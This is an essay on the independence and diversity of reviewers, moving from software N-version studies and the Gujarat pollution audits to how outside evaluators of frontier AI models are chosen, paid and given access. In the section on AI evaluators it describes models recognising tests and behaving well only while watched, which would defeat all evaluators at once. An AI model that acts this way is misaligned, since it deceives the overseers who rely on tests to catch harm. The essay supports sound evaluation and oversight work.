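People who work separately can still make the same mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several programmers or teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026) dates the method to 1978. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, two or more will fail on the same input about three times in a million.

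In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program. Each version had to pass 200 test inputs before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

The programs were very reliable individually, and six of the 27 never failed. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

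Some of the students had made the same mistake without copying from each other. For example, the program had to compare angles, and several students compared the angles' cosines instead. This is correct in pure mathematics, but it can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds its numbers. A competent reviewer might approve a shortcut like this.

Several versions can still be much better than one. The experiment showed that engineers cannot calculate the benefit by multiplying the failure rates together.

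### The chance that two reviewers miss the same flaw

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already explained why this multiplication fails. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. If one program fails on an input, the input is probably a hard one, so the next program is more likely to fail on it too. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applied the same mathematics to finding flaws.

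Suppose a certain kind of reviewer misses flaw *x* with probability *m*(*x*). If two such reviewers work separately, the chance that both miss it is *m*(*x*)². The chance that both miss a randomly chosen flaw is the average of this over all flaws:

E[*m*²] = E[*m*]² + Var(*m*)

Here E[*m*] is the average chance of missing a flaw, and Var(*m*), the variance, measures how much that chance differs from flaw to flaw. Multiplying the two miss rates gives the right answer only if the variance is zero, meaning all flaws are equally hard to find. Real flaws vary in difficulty, so multiplying always underestimates the chance that two similar reviewers will both miss a flaw, even if they have never met.

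For example, suppose half the flaws in a system are coding mistakes, which a reviewer misses 10% of the time, and half are design mistakes, which the reviewer misses 90% of the time. The average miss rate is 0.5, and each rate is 0.4 away from it, so the variance is 0.16. Two such reviewers both miss a flaw with probability 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to people who use different methods, in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989). If the reviewers' miss probabilities are *a* and *b*, the chance that both miss a random flaw is:

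E[*ab*] = E[*a*]E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*)

The covariance, Cov(*a*, *b*), is positive if both reviewers find the same flaws hard, and negative if one tends to find the other's hard flaws easy. When it is negative, the reviewers are less likely to both miss a flaw than if they were independent. For example, if the second reviewer misses 90% of the coding mistakes and 10% of the design mistakes, the covariance is −0.16 and the chance that both miss a flaw falls to 0.09.

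| | Coding mistakes | Design mistakes | All flaws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First reviewer misses | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| First reviewer and a similar one both miss | 1% | 81% | 41% |
| First reviewer and one with reversed strengths both miss | 9% | 9% | 9% |

It would take 17 reviewers of the first kind to do better than this one pair with opposite strengths.

The same numbers apply when the first reviewer is the author. After the author has checked the work and fixed the flaws they found, 90% of the remaining flaws are design mistakes. A reviewer with the author's strengths will find 18% of the remaining flaws, while one with the opposite strengths will find 82%. The two reviewers are equally good at finding an average flaw, but the author has already removed most of the flaws that the reviewer with the same strengths is good at finding.

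Even a much weaker reviewer can be useful if their misses follow a different pattern from the author's. Here, a reviewer who finds only 18% of flaws, but is equally likely to find any of them, adds as much as a second reviewer who finds 50% but shares the author's strengths.

Few reviewers have exactly opposite strengths, as in this example, but whatever their strengths, a mixed pair misses no more flaws than the average of the two matched pairs. This is because (*a* − *b*)² is never negative, so *ab* is never greater than the average of *a*² and *b*². Littlewood and colleagues point out that mixing is better when the matched pairs are equally good. Two reviewers of the same kind may still be the best choice if that kind is far better than the other.

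### Checkers and testers on the railways

Littlewood and colleagues illustrated the model with an experiment on railway signalling software. The researchers recruited 88 computer science students and taught them the basics of signalling. Half then learned to find faults by reading code, and half by running tests. Each student examined two programs, each with eight planted faults that came from real work at signalling contractors. The final data covered 27 students who read code and 36 who ran tests.

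The table shows the percentage of faults that would remain undetected. The figures for pairs are calculated from the students' individual results, because no pairs worked together.

| | Program 1 | Program 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One checker | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One tester | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
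| One of each, if their misses were independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair did best on both programs, although the testers did worse than the checkers on average. In Program 2, it also did better than it would have if testers and checkers had missed faults independently. One fault was missed by 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers, and another by 81% of the checkers but only 28% of the testers. In Program 1, testers and checkers tended slightly to miss the same faults, so the pair did a little worse than it would have under independence, but still better than two checkers.

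Four of the 16 faults involved labels that describe a train's route over sections of track. Engineers work out these labels from a rule, and they make mistakes both in writing them and in checking other people's. Checkers missed these four faults 70% of the time, and testers missed them 29% of the time. Testers did worse on the other 12 faults, missing 55% compared with the checkers' 33%. A checker has to apply the same rule that confused the engineer who wrote the label, while a tester can notice that the program does the wrong thing without repeating that engineer's reasoning.

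The participants were students, and the researchers chose only faults that both methods could detect. Real programs also contain flaws that neither method can detect, so the benefit of mixing methods might be smaller in practice than in these figures.

A method can be very good at finding faults that hardly matter, so finding the most flaws does not necessarily make a system safest. Littlewood and colleagues therefore derived a second version of their results that weights each fault by how often it causes a failure.

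### Estimating what nobody found

If two reviewers work separately and each list the flaws they find, the overlap between their lists gives a rough estimate of how many flaws both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. For example, they mark and release some fish, then catch a second batch and see what fraction of it is marked.

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found 10 of the first reviewer's 20, so that reviewer seems to find about half of all flaws. The second reviewer's 15 flaws are then about half of the total, which suggests a total of 30. In general, the estimate is the product of the two counts divided by the overlap, here 20 × 15 / 10. Together, the reviewers found 25 different flaws, so about 5 remain.

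This method works if one reviewer's chance of finding a flaw doesn't depend on whether the other found it. If the reviewers think alike, they will find more of the same flaws, and the estimate will be too low. Suppose a system has 50 coding mistakes and 50 design mistakes, and two reviewers each miss 10% of the coding mistakes and 90% of the design mistakes, as in the earlier example. Each finds 50 flaws, and on average 41 of those are the same. Together they have found 59 different flaws, and the method estimates a total of 61, which would leave 2 undiscovered when there are really 41.

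Reviewers with opposite strengths produce the reverse error, an overestimate. If each again finds 50 of the 100 flaws but only 9 are in common, the estimate is 278, although together they have found 91. The calculation gives a lower total when the reviewers' findings overlap more, whatever the cause of the overlap. The estimate is therefore most useful when there are separate grounds to think that the reviewers miss different things.

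The student teams that used STRIDE provide some grounds of this kind, because at least one team found each threat, although average recall was 0.36. In the best case, where every threat is equally hard to find, five teams working separately would together miss about 11% of the threats in the catalogue (0.64⁵). If the threats varied in difficulty, the teams would miss more.

### AI evaluators who share their methods

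Nobody seems to have estimated these quantities for the people who evaluate AI models, so applying the formulas to them takes some guesswork. There are reasons to expect a large covariance. Evaluators often run the same kinds of benchmark and look for bad intent in the same kinds of transcript. If a developer has already fixed the problems that a benchmark reveals, most of the remaining problems will be ones that an outsider cannot find by rerunning it. Similarly, in the retests of published defences, an outsider who repeated the attacks from the original papers would have got the same results.

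Evaluation awareness could produce an even stronger correlation, because a model that recognises tests can mislead every evaluator at once. Suppose five evaluators look for a harmful behaviour. For each evaluator, there is a 30% chance that the model recognises the tests and behaves well. If it doesn't recognise them, the evaluator has an 80% chance of detecting the behaviour. Each evaluator then misses the behaviour 44% of the time. If the model recognises each evaluator's tests independently, all five miss the behaviour only 1.6% of the time. If the tests are so similar that the model recognises all of them or none, all five miss it just over 30% of the time, and adding more evaluators would not get the figure below 30%.

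This is roughly the worry METR had about Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, and it applies equally to outside tests that look artificial. Another evaluator with similar scenarios would add less than evidence from real use, or than a way to examine the model's internal workings that didn't depend on its behavior in the test. These methods would also miss some problems, since a model may behave well in ordinary use until it has a better opportunity to misbehave, but they matter for the calculation because they miss different problems than the tests do.

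The same problem arises with AI reviewers. Shape of Code notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people have started experimenting with many versions of a program again. Reviewing a program or a safety case many times is now just as cheap. But repeated runs of one model closely match the situation in Eckhardt and Lee's formula. The runs differ at random, so a second run will catch some of what the first missed, but each flaw is about as hard for the model to find every time. Using different models may help more, though models trained on much the same text could well share many mistakes.

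For the same reason, Mythos 5 was more useful as one of several reviewers of Anthropic's work than it would have been alone. METR, Mythos 5 and Anthropic's own staff worked in different ways and found different problems, as one would expect from the railway data, although they also had very different access.

A developer that can afford two outside reviews should therefore consider what each reviewer is likely to miss, as well as how good each one is. A less experienced team that interviews staff or investigates incidents may add more than a second team that runs similar tests to the first. The developer could also ask both teams to examine the same version of a report and submit their findings before comparing notes, which would at least let it measure how much the findings overlap.

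The developer could also plant errors in a copy of the report, as the railway researchers did with their programs. This would measure directly which errors each reviewer tends to miss and whether two reviewers miss the same ones. The exercise would take reviewers' time and could test only for errors the developer had thought of.

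## Who chooses and pays the reviewer

None of the software studies compared equally skilled reviewers who differed only in who hired them. Economists came much closer in a field experiment on pollution audits in India. Some audit firms worked at the same time for factories that chose and paid their own auditors and for factories that did neither. These firms reported violations much more often at the second group.

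### Bias without lies

A reviewer who hopes for another contract can favour the client without writing anything false. Many problems could reasonably be rated either minor or significant, and a reviewer who is short of time has to choose which doubts to pursue. If most of these decisions favour the client, the review will be too lenient, even though the reviewer could defend each one.

Credit ratings provide some evidence of this. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

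Selection can bias the result even if no reviewer cares about money. Suppose a product has a serious flaw, and each of five laboratories has a 20% chance of missing it, independently of the others. If an outsider assigns one laboratory at random, the product has a 20% chance of passing. If the manufacturer can try the laboratories one after another and publish the first clean report, the product's chance of passing is 67%. If the product has to satisfy all five, the chance is about 1 in 3,000. The laboratories are equally good and honest in all three cases. Disagreement between reviewers therefore helps a manufacturer that needs only one clean report, but protects the public when the product must satisfy several.

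Whoever commissions a review may also decide what it covers. Anthropic did not know that its biological-weapons filters were missing, so it cannot have steered METR away from the gap. But a developer that knew about such a gap could get an accurate and favourable review by asking the reviewer to look at something else.

Finally, reviewers may come to like the people they review. Duflo and colleagues cite the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who suggested that auditors find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial when they are deeply involved in their clients' interests. If so, changing who pays might not help much.

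### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for factories with high pollution potential. The factory hires an auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and the air, and sends a report to the state's pollution regulator.

The system's rules included several safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, a firm could serve the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the economists that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements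 they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The economists put about half of them, chosen at random, into a reformed system for the 2009 and 2010 audits. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
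- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the others got 40,000 or 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at some plants in the old system. They found 56% of readings within the legal limits, while the auditors had reported a compliance rate 29 percentage points higher. For dust from boiler chimneys, the colleges found 59% of plants over the limit, while the auditors had reported 7%.

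The auditors' false readings tended to fall just below the limit, perhaps because a plant that narrowly complies attracts less attention than one that seems unusually clean. The table shows the share of dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but the table shows that auditors still reported too many readings just inside the limit.

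In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems. When Duflo and colleagues compared readings by the same firm, those taken at plants in the reformed system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance. So better auditors joining the reformed system does not explain the result, and these auditors could report honestly when they had reason to. This is some evidence against the idea that auditors cannot be impartial, but it is limited because someone who visits a factory three times a year has little chance to make friends there.

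The plants responded to the more honest reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system, mostly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for some of this difference, and limiting the influence of extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of rarely closing a plant or cutting off its power unless pollution was far over the limit.

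The economists could not separate the effects of the four changes. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests this pay mattered, but they had not randomised its timing. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Auditors could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked their work. Re-checks would deter little if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor, and random assignment would not help if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

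This is the strongest evidence available that choice and payment corrupt reviews, but it mostly concerns fabricated numbers rather than subtle bias. A second engineer could also repeat the measurements in this setting, which nobody can do in the same way for a judgement that the risk from an AI model is "very low". The benefits may also fade after more than two years, for example if the engineers doing the re-checks began to collude with the auditors.

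### Certified card terminals

In security certification, the manufacturer often chooses and pays the laboratory, which is the arrangement that Gujarat's reform replaced. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson described how they broke two of Britain's most widely used card terminals, the devices in shops where customers insert their bank cards and type in their PINs.

Both terminals had passed Visa's security evaluation. A terminal could pass in one of four ways, for example if defeating its tamper detection would cost an attacker more than $25,000. The three Cambridge researchers bought their terminals online for less than $20 each. One terminal had a compartment for optional expansion cards, and they pushed a bent paperclip through a hole inside it to reach the wire that carried data from the customer's card. They drilled a tiny hole in the other terminal and used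 a needle. The card and terminal exchanged the PIN without encryption, so either method gave them enough information to make a working magnetic-strip copy of the card. They later repeated the attack on a terminal from a London shop for a BBC programme.

Drimer and colleagues partly blame the evaluation market. A manufacturer will naturally choose the cheapest and least demanding laboratory, so the laboratories compete to be both. Official bodies license the laboratories but appeared never to have withdrawn a licence, for fear of undermining confidence in the system.

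The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the flaws. The researchers never saw the secret evaluation reports, and they could not compare these terminals with ones evaluated by laboratories that someone else paid. They also suspected that no cheap, compact terminal could meet the requirements. If so, a strict laboratory would have had to fail every product, and the people who wrote the requirements were partly to blame.

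Electronic Payments International's *Researchers at the University of Cambridge’s Computer Laboratory* quotes APACS, the British banks' trade association, as saying "The evaluation process did not fail". APACS's reason was that the devices had passed at the stated level of protection. This is hard to accept, because APACS's own published requirements said that a terminal should detect a PIN tap or respond to it automatically, and the terminal that had passed its evaluation did neither.

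It was also unclear who could discipline the laboratory. APACS would not name the laboratory. GCHQ, the British agency responsible for Common Criteria certification, said that the terminal had only been "evaluated" under that standard and not "certified". Few shopkeepers would have known the difference, but it meant that GCHQ had not overseen the work.

The people who relied on the evaluation had even less influence over it. Banks approved the terminals and shops bought them, but cardholders had no say, even though banks often accused them of negligence after a fraud. Murdoch, Bond and Anderson (2012), in *How Certification Systems Fail*, trace most of the banking industry's certification standards to a 1970 task force report that Willis Ware and others wrote for the US Department of Defense. The department would itself have suffered if it had trusted an insecure computer, whereas a bank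 that can blame its customers has less reason to want a strict laboratory. Light Blue Touchpaper's *How Certification Systems Fail*, a blog post about the article, adds that a failed certification can do wider harm when it is used as evidence in court. Drimer and colleagues report that banks' expert witnesses had already cited a terminal's certification in court this way.

### New York's bias audits

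A company may even be able to choose whether to be audited at all. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to get an independent bias audit every year and publish the results.

The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the rate at which the tool selects people from one race or gender group by the rate for the group with the highest rate. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), this law does not require employers to act on a disparity, and employers decide for themselves whether it covers them.

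Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits and 13 had posted notices telling applicants about the tools. Nobody can tell from outside how many of the others broke the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs. Employers who expect an embarrassing ratio have the most reason to decide this, so the published audits could make hiring tools look fairer than they are, even if every auditor is honest. Something similar may have happened in Gujarat, where about 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants in the old system were among them.

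The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. In a newsletter reposted on the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller's office said the city had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit. The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

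Gujarat's regulator was much tougher. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off utilities to about one in ten of the plants that later submitted audits. More honest reports probably would not have reduced pollution if plants had no reason to fear them. New York's law could therefore change little even if its auditors were perfectly independent.

### The dispute over AI evaluators

The independence of AI evaluators became a prominent issue in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Six days later, the AI Evaluator Forum published *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories.

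The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose conflicts of interest. In their view, an AI company should not own or govern its evaluator, do other significant business with it, or tie any reward to the evaluator's findings. They also want evaluators protected from retaliation, including lawsuits, and reliably funded even after unflattering results. Each company should have several evaluators and let them explain where they disagree.

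These conditions would prevent the most blatant conflicts of interest, but a developer could still choose and pay its evaluators. The rule about rewards covers payment under the current contract more clearly than an evaluator's hope of winning another. The funding condition addresses that hope better, although the letter does not specify where the money should come from. Several signatories work for METR, Transluce and other evaluators, so they have a direct interest in the terms, but they also know better than most people what can go wrong.

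*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that METR has said it takes no funding from frontier AI developers. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But METR still needs developers to give it access to their staff and internal records, and they can refuse. An evaluator that loses a developer's cooperation might be unable to do much of its work, so even reviewers that developers don't pay can have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

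Critics have also pointed to personal ties. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR says the appointment came after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. AI companies and safety officials say that the research community has always been small, and that people from frontier labs are well suited to evaluating models.

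Nothing in Curi's account suggests that the marriage influenced the investigation. METR's findings about the incident were far more alarming than OpenAI's, which one would not expect from a reviewer biased in OpenAI's favor. Still, an evaluator should disclose such ties before publishing, so that readers do not first learn about them from a journalist.

*Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad*, an essay by a writer associated with the campaign group ControlAI, makes a broader attack. It argues that evaluation organisations are not independent of AI companies, despite claiming to be, and that evaluations move the burden of proof away from the companies. The second objection would apply even to an independent evaluator. If evaluators have to show that a model is dangerous before anyone will stop its release, the developer benefits from every inconclusive test. But this depends on how people use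 evaluations, since a regulator could instead refuse permission to release a model until an evaluator is satisfied.

Embedding evaluators in a company could strengthen their social ties to its staff. Krywko interviewed Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Chiodo worries that auditors with a desk at the company will go to staff drinks on Fridays, make friends and find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

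Chiodo also thinks that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are as useless to them as none. He would like an audit team to have an expert for every role on the development team. Both ideas seem right, but they make the social problem harder, because auditors would talk to staff every day and the people best qualified to audit an AI developer have often worked for one. The Gujarat results offer little reassurance here, because those auditors rarely saw each plant.

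METR agreed with nearly all of Anthropic's claims, but this does not show whether METR was captured, because an independent reviewer of a careful company would also agree often. The problems METR found in Anthropic's reasoning count against capture, though a reviewer might be frank about the reasoning and still hesitate to reject a conclusion. In Gujarat, too, the reports alone did not prove that auditors were lying, because plants might really have kept their pollution just under the limit to save money. Only the re-checks ruled this out. Anthropic's estimate of a research speed-up just below its own threshold could likewise be biased or correct, and someone else would have to redo the estimate from the same evidence to find out.

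### Comparing the remedies

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable reviewer. They also recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and auditors in either direction, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

| Remedy | What it mainly reduces | What it leaves |
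| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled fees | Dependence on the client's money | The client's choice of reviewer |
| Assigned reviewers | Shopping for leniency and fear of dismissal | Friendships and side payments |
| Random re-checks | Careless or false results | Judgements that are hard to repeat |
| Cooling-off periods | The influence of past and future jobs | Fees and selection |
| An auditor of auditors | Bad reviews that go unpunished | The overseer's own reluctance to act |

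Pooled fees do little if the developer still decides who receives them, so an AI fund would need an outside body to assign the reviewers. That body could draw at random from the qualified reviewers in each field, but not across fields, because a virologist and a specialist in model weights are not interchangeable. Reviewers also need time to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year in such cases. Some fields may have only two or three suitable organisations. Assignment would then hardly change who does the review, but it would still stop a developer from replacing a reviewer it disliked.

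The case for letting developers choose their reviewers is that a reviewer can benefit from a reputation for accuracy. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence, in related work, that auditors with such a reputation could charge more, even in Gujarat. AI developers who want to convince sceptics have a reason to hire a strict reviewer, and Anthropic may have chosen METR partly for that reason. But this works best for developers who expect to do well. The choice of reviewer matters most when a developer has something to hide, and that developer would avoid a strict one.

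Cooling-off periods are easier to introduce, but they clearly reduce the number of qualified reviewers when experts are scarce. They would exclude fewer people if the ban covered only a person's former employer, so that someone leaving Anthropic could review OpenAI immediately. These periods would not solve the payment problem. Gujarat had a related rule that barred auditors from serving the same plant for more than three years, but false reports were still common, presumably because an auditor known for leniency could always find another plant.

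Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002 to oversee the auditors of public companies, and it can investigate and fine them. The proposed AI body could withdraw a reviewer's accreditation. The Gujarat and card-terminal cases suggest that this power is not enough. Gujarat's regulator could decertify dishonest auditors, but its review of their reports was mostly a formality. In the card-terminal case, the bodies that licensed security laboratories seem never to have removed one.

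An overseer that routinely repeats some of the work is more likely to find problems it can act on. If a reviewer invents ten results and the overseer rechecks a random 20% of all results, it has an 89% chance of rechecking at least one of the invented ones. For AI, a second team could rerun a random selection of a reviewer's tests, or examine the same section of a risk report without seeing the first team's verdict. Rerunning tests is better for checking measurements, while a separate examination is better for checking arguments, on which two honest teams may still disagree.

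Drimer and colleagues propose a reward for anyone who finds a vulnerability in a certified product, $10,000 or $100,000 depending on the level of the evaluation. The body that licensed the evaluating laboratory would pay it, which would give that body a financial reason to prevent careless evaluations. This could work for claims about AI safeguards that have a clear test of failure, such as a claim that an agent resists planted instructions. It would not work for a rating such as "low risk", because no single discovery would prove the rating wrong.

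The Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and the economists tentatively estimated its benefits at $7,300 per plant. AI reviews cost far more, but fees are unlikely to be the main obstacle for companies that spend billions on computing. An outside body could collect the fees and choose the reviewer without much technical difficulty. The reviewer would still need access to the developer's models, records and staff, which the developer could refuse unless the law required it.

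## What the reviewer may see and publish

Even a reviewer whom the developer neither chose nor paid would depend on the developer for evidence. In AI, a contract usually determines what the reviewer may see and how much of it they may publish. Restricted access makes the reviewer's conclusions less reliable, and limits on publication make them harder for anyone else to check.

### From public documents to internal systems

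A reviewer who has only public documents can check the developer's reasoning but mostly has to accept its factual claims. Brundage and colleagues note that published material rarely gives the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

Access to the model lets reviewers make their own measurements. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4, and lets the testers use their own methods. But testers often have little time. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it could use the model and see its reasoning for 10 business days, and ran only a few tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. If one of those scores had been wrong, METR would probably have noticed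 only if the score conflicted with its own measurements.

A reviewer with internal documents can compare what the developer publishes with what it knows. For its May 2026 review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR (2026) also used evidence from its March review, including five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public sabotage report, a draft of Anthropic's own internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The private version of the August report was even more revealing, because Anthropic was less sure there than in the public version about the size of its research speed-up.

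A reviewer can request a document only if it knows or guesses that the document exists. Employees can help by mentioning an experiment that failed or a worry that nobody wrote down. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says that employees "help you find your blind spots" (NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). But employees can be wrong about their own work, like the programmers in METR's trial who wrongly thought AI had made them faster. They may also be less frank if their employer knows who spoke to the reviewer.

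The deepest access lets a reviewer search the developer's messages, code and records of what its models did, and so choose the evidence. Suppose a model misbehaves in one transcript in 10,000. A reviewer who reads 3,000 transcripts chosen at random has a 26% chance of seeing at least one case. If the sample contains none, the reviewer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Neither calculation works if the developer picks the transcripts, even honestly, because its search may have the same gaps as its monitoring. For example, a search of flagged chats would have missed the problem with Anthropic's contractor platforms.

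### The four AI Assurance Levels

In Brundage and colleagues' scheme of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), auditors at higher levels see more and take less on trust.

| Level | Status in January 2026 | What the auditor still takes on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | The peak of current practice, and the recommended baseline for frontier AI | Much of what the company supplies, and most things beyond the particular system under review |
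| AAL-2 | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers | Some of the company's statements, though the auditor sees more non-public information and considers risks across the company |
| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | That the company is not engaged in serious, well-hidden deception |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | Very little, since the auditor can rule out deception large enough to matter |

The entry for AAL-3 follows from the definition of AAL-4. If auditors can rule out serious deception only at AAL-4, the top level, then at AAL-3 they must still assume some good faith.

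The levels amount to a threat model for the audit itself, with the developer as a possible adversary. An auditor at AAL-2 could find many honest mistakes, including the kind that METR found in Anthropic's reports. Ruling out deception is much harder, because the auditor would presumably have to establish that the model it tested is the one the company runs, that the records are complete, and that there are no secret training runs elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues want companies and funders to pay for research into how auditors could do this.

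METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, because METR worked inside the company and saw a lot of private data. But it covered only one question, and METR did not have access to the unreleased models.

An audit can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues point out that a change to a model or the software around it can make a correct finding misleading within days. They want each finding to come with the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions fail. METR's November verdict on Anthropic's automated research concerned the models as of 15 July, nearly four months before the verdict appeared.

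An assurance level describes how confident the auditor can be, and readers can share that confidence only if they trust the auditor. At any level, the auditor might publish everything or only a verdict.

### The agreements of 2026

Under earlier arrangements, METR had to submit some evaluation reports to companies for approval. It negotiated better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report*, the pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. None of the four companies could veto the public report. In May, Anthropic still had a general veto over METR's review of the section on automated research, but did not use it.

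In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting "employee-like access". The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto the team's conclusions.

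On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; Transluce, which builds tools for examining model behaviour; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings.

The first table compares what the reviewers may see and on what terms. A dash marks a gap in the comparison.

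| Agreement | Access | Payment | Approval of people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR and Anthropic, May | Private documents and written answers | None | — |
| METR and Anthropic, from October | Internal tools and data, from inside the company | None, but free use of models | — |
| METR's four-company pilot | Each company's best internal models, with raw reasoning, and private information about their use and monitoring | None | — |
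| Apollo Research and OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, for four months | — | OpenAI pre-approves the employees Apollo can talk to freely |
| Goodfire and OpenAI | The internal workings of models, mainly during training | — | — |
| METR and OpenAI | Samples of models, transcripts and monitoring records from one large training run | None | — |
| Transluce and OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents, for six weeks | None, but OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI approves the Transluce staff |

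The second table covers publication.

| Agreement | Redaction | Veto | Reporting of limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR and Anthropic, May | No specific redactions | General, but unused | METR tries to mark conclusions that draw on private evidence |
| METR and Anthropic, from October | Any non-public information | None | METR may disclose that redactions occurred and whether its findings depend on them |
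| METR's four-company pilot | Any non-public information about the company | None, but companies could leave without notice | METR noted redactions only if it thought them highly relevant |
| Apollo Research and OpenAI | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | None, but employees' statements need confirmation | Apollo may explain how redactions and refusals limit its findings |
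| Goodfire and OpenAI | Confidential information | None, but OpenAI may ask for delays | — |
| METR and OpenAI | Confidential information | None, but OpenAI may ask for delays | — |
| Transluce and OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information | None, but no results on internal-only models | Transluce will list its requests for more access and OpenAI's answers |

A veto can influence a review even if nobody uses it, because the reviewer writes knowing that it exists. METR acknowledged a similar pressure in its four-company pilot, which had no veto. It wrote that its need for good working relationships affected the pilot's design and some smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the risk.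 METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a shaky claim is often good practice, but a reviewer who didn't need those relationships might have investigated such a claim further.

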